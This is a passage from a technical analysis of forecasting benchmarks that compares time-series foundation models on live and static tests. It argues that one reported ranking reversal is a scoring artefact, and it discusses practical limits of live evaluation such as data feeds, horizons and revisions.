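| | CRPS | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.172 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.117 |
| Temperature at San Francisco airport | MAPE | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
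| | CRPS | 0.438 | 0.408 | 0.499 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.345 |

*LiveHouse-TS* computes CRPS from quantile losses and describes it as weighted, which usually means divided by the size of the series. On that scale, a single-number forecast would have a CRPS about equal to its MAPE, and a good distribution would have a slightly lower CRPS. Moirai 2 and Toto fit this pattern, but for Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM, CRPS is 10 to 20 times MAPE.

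Chronos-2's CRPS of 0.112 on Bitcoin is strangely high. If a model predicts a bell-shaped distribution centred exactly on the outcome, with standard deviation $s$, its CRPS from nine quantiles is about $0.25s$. To reach 0.112 with such a forecast, Chronos-2 would have needed a standard deviation of about 45 percent of the price for the next 24 hours. No other benchmark has found anything similar.

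The CRPS of Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 looks like that of the classical methods, which forecast single numbers. The system's builders turned those numbers into distributions by adding randomly drawn past errors to them (a residual bootstrap). They give two conflicting accounts of what happens when a foundation model returns only a single number. In one, the system builds a distribution with the same bootstrap or by calling the model repeatedly. In the other, it uses the single number for every quantile. Neither should apply to these three models, which all produce quantiles. Most likely, the software scored them with the method meant for point forecasts, or on a different scale from the other five.

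There are also signs that the two groups were not scored on the same forecasts. For the airport temperatures, the builders report the standard deviation of each method's squared error across forecasts. It is between 25.7 and 27.4 for Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and the four classical methods, and between 0.7 and 3.9 for the other five foundation models. Methods as different as a moving average and Chronos-2 are unlikely to have such similar figures unless all seven went badly wrong on the same one or more forecasts, perhaps because of a faulty reading. The other five were apparently not scored on those forecasts. The builders attribute the reversal to some models coping better when the data change, but Toto is second on CRPS and has the worst rank of all on this measure of stability.

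Two of their other analyses contradict the reversal. One compares the eight foundation models only on forecasts that both members of a pair completed. By CRPS, Chronos-2 ranks first, winning 63.4 percent of its comparisons, followed by TiRex with 61.5 percent and Moirai 2 with 54.6 percent. The other analysis ranks all the methods by CRPS in each week from 27 to 30. First place changes among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS, and Moirai 2 never ranks first. The reversal is therefore probably an artefact of the scoring, and it shouldn't count as evidence against static benchmarks.

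### How far live and static rankings agree

Four foundation models ran on TIME and on all three live platforms, so their central forecasts can be compared roughly. The TIME row uses old data, and the TS-Arena row comes from the 2025 backtest.

| Test | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 | TiRex | Moirai 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, MASE ratio (lower is better) | 0.662 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.703 |
| TS-Arena, rating (higher is better) | 1289 | 1240 | 1270 | 1263 |
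| Impermanent, average rank on MASE (lower is better) | 3.34 | 2.98 | 2.94 | 3.03 |
| LiveHouse-TS, average rank on RMSE (lower is better) | 3.80 | 3.30 | 4.00 | 4.70 |

All four beat every classical method in each of the three live rows, so leakage alone doesn't explain their advantage over simple methods on static benchmarks. Their order changes from test to test. Chronos-2 ranks first on TIME and TS-Arena but last of the four on Impermanent, where the gaps are tiny.

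The agreement is clearer with more models. Eight models that ran on both TIME and TS-Arena rank in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.9. The newest versions of Chronos, TimesFM, TiRex and Moirai come first on both, followed by Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM 2.0, then Sundial and the original Moirai. TIME has few energy series and TS-Arena has only energy series, so shared data doesn't explain the agreement. But the agreement comes mostly from the gaps between generations of models, and the surplus rounds in the TS-Arena backtest weaken the case that it tests models on unseen data. These results support using a static benchmark to pick a shortlist, but neither kind of test has yet reliably ranked the models within one.

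### What live testing costs

Live benchmarks cover a narrow range of data because they need feeds that are prompt, continuous and free. TS-Arena covers only energy, and Impermanent only GitHub. Hospital admissions or a retailer's sales rarely have such a feed. Meyer and colleagues also left electricity from coal and natural gas out of TS-Arena. Those plants often stand idle for long periods and then start up when there is little wind or sun, which a model can't foresee from past output alone. The researchers plan to bring these series back once the platform can supply other inputs, such as weather forecasts. Until then, the benchmark leaves out some of the series that grid operators find hardest to forecast.

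A model that joins in December has no results for July, and scoring it on July's rounds would be unfair because its developers may have seen the outcomes. TS-Arena now ranks a model only after four weeks of results, with complete forecasts for at least half of a challenge's tasks. LiveHouse-TS compares two models only if they share at least 30 scored forecasts from five datasets over seven days. These rules keep newcomers from topping the table by luck, but a month of winter results is still weak evidence of skill in summer, and a week is too short for almost any purpose.

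Developers who don't want to wait can use TS-Arena's quarterly snapshots, which contain the inputs, the outcomes and the forecasts that other models submitted at the time. TS-Arena's *Backtesting Archive* requires a training cutoff before the test period starts, and developers must state that their results are not official rankings. This is the same approach as Nicolaysen's, except that the other models' forecasts were made in advance.

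LiveHouse-TS requests each forecast from the participant's own server instead of downloading the model. This makes it easy to join and protects private models, but nobody other than the participant can check that the same model answered in June and in July. The ranking therefore applies to a forecasting service that its owner may keep improving.

Grid operators and statistical offices often correct figures after publishing them, so a later test on corrected data gives a model cleaner input than it would have had on the day. TS-Arena keeps every version of each value with the dates on which it was current, and can reconstruct what was known at any moment. It probably couldn't do this for the 2025 backtest, since the team loaded that year's data afterwards. LiveHouse-TS records the time each value describes, the time it became public and the time the system collected it. A model may use a value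 only if it was public when the forecast was due. Benchmark builders also have to decide beforehand whether to score forecasts against the first published value or the corrected one, because the choice can change which model wins.

LiveHouse-TS set aside 7 of its 17 datasets because observations were sometimes missing. Impermanent always leaves out the latest round in case its data are incomplete, and accepts a day if data for at least 90 percent of its hours have arrived. A day with two missing hours passes this test, but unless someone adjusts its total, the total will be about 8 percent too low on average, and a model that forecast the true number will be penalized.

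Nobody can score a forecast before its horizon has passed. TS-Arena's horizons were one and three days in 2025, and its website now lists one day and one week. LiveHouse-TS includes yearly figures for China's economic output with a five-year horizon, so its first complete score will not arrive until about 2030. Ten non-overlapping forecasts take ten weeks at a one-week horizon and ten years at a one-year horizon.

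For long horizons, the practical choice is to score models on data recorded after their release, provided the models are old enough. Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, so by December 2026 an evaluator could score its year-ahead forecasts this way. The same test of Timestral won't be possible until October 2027.
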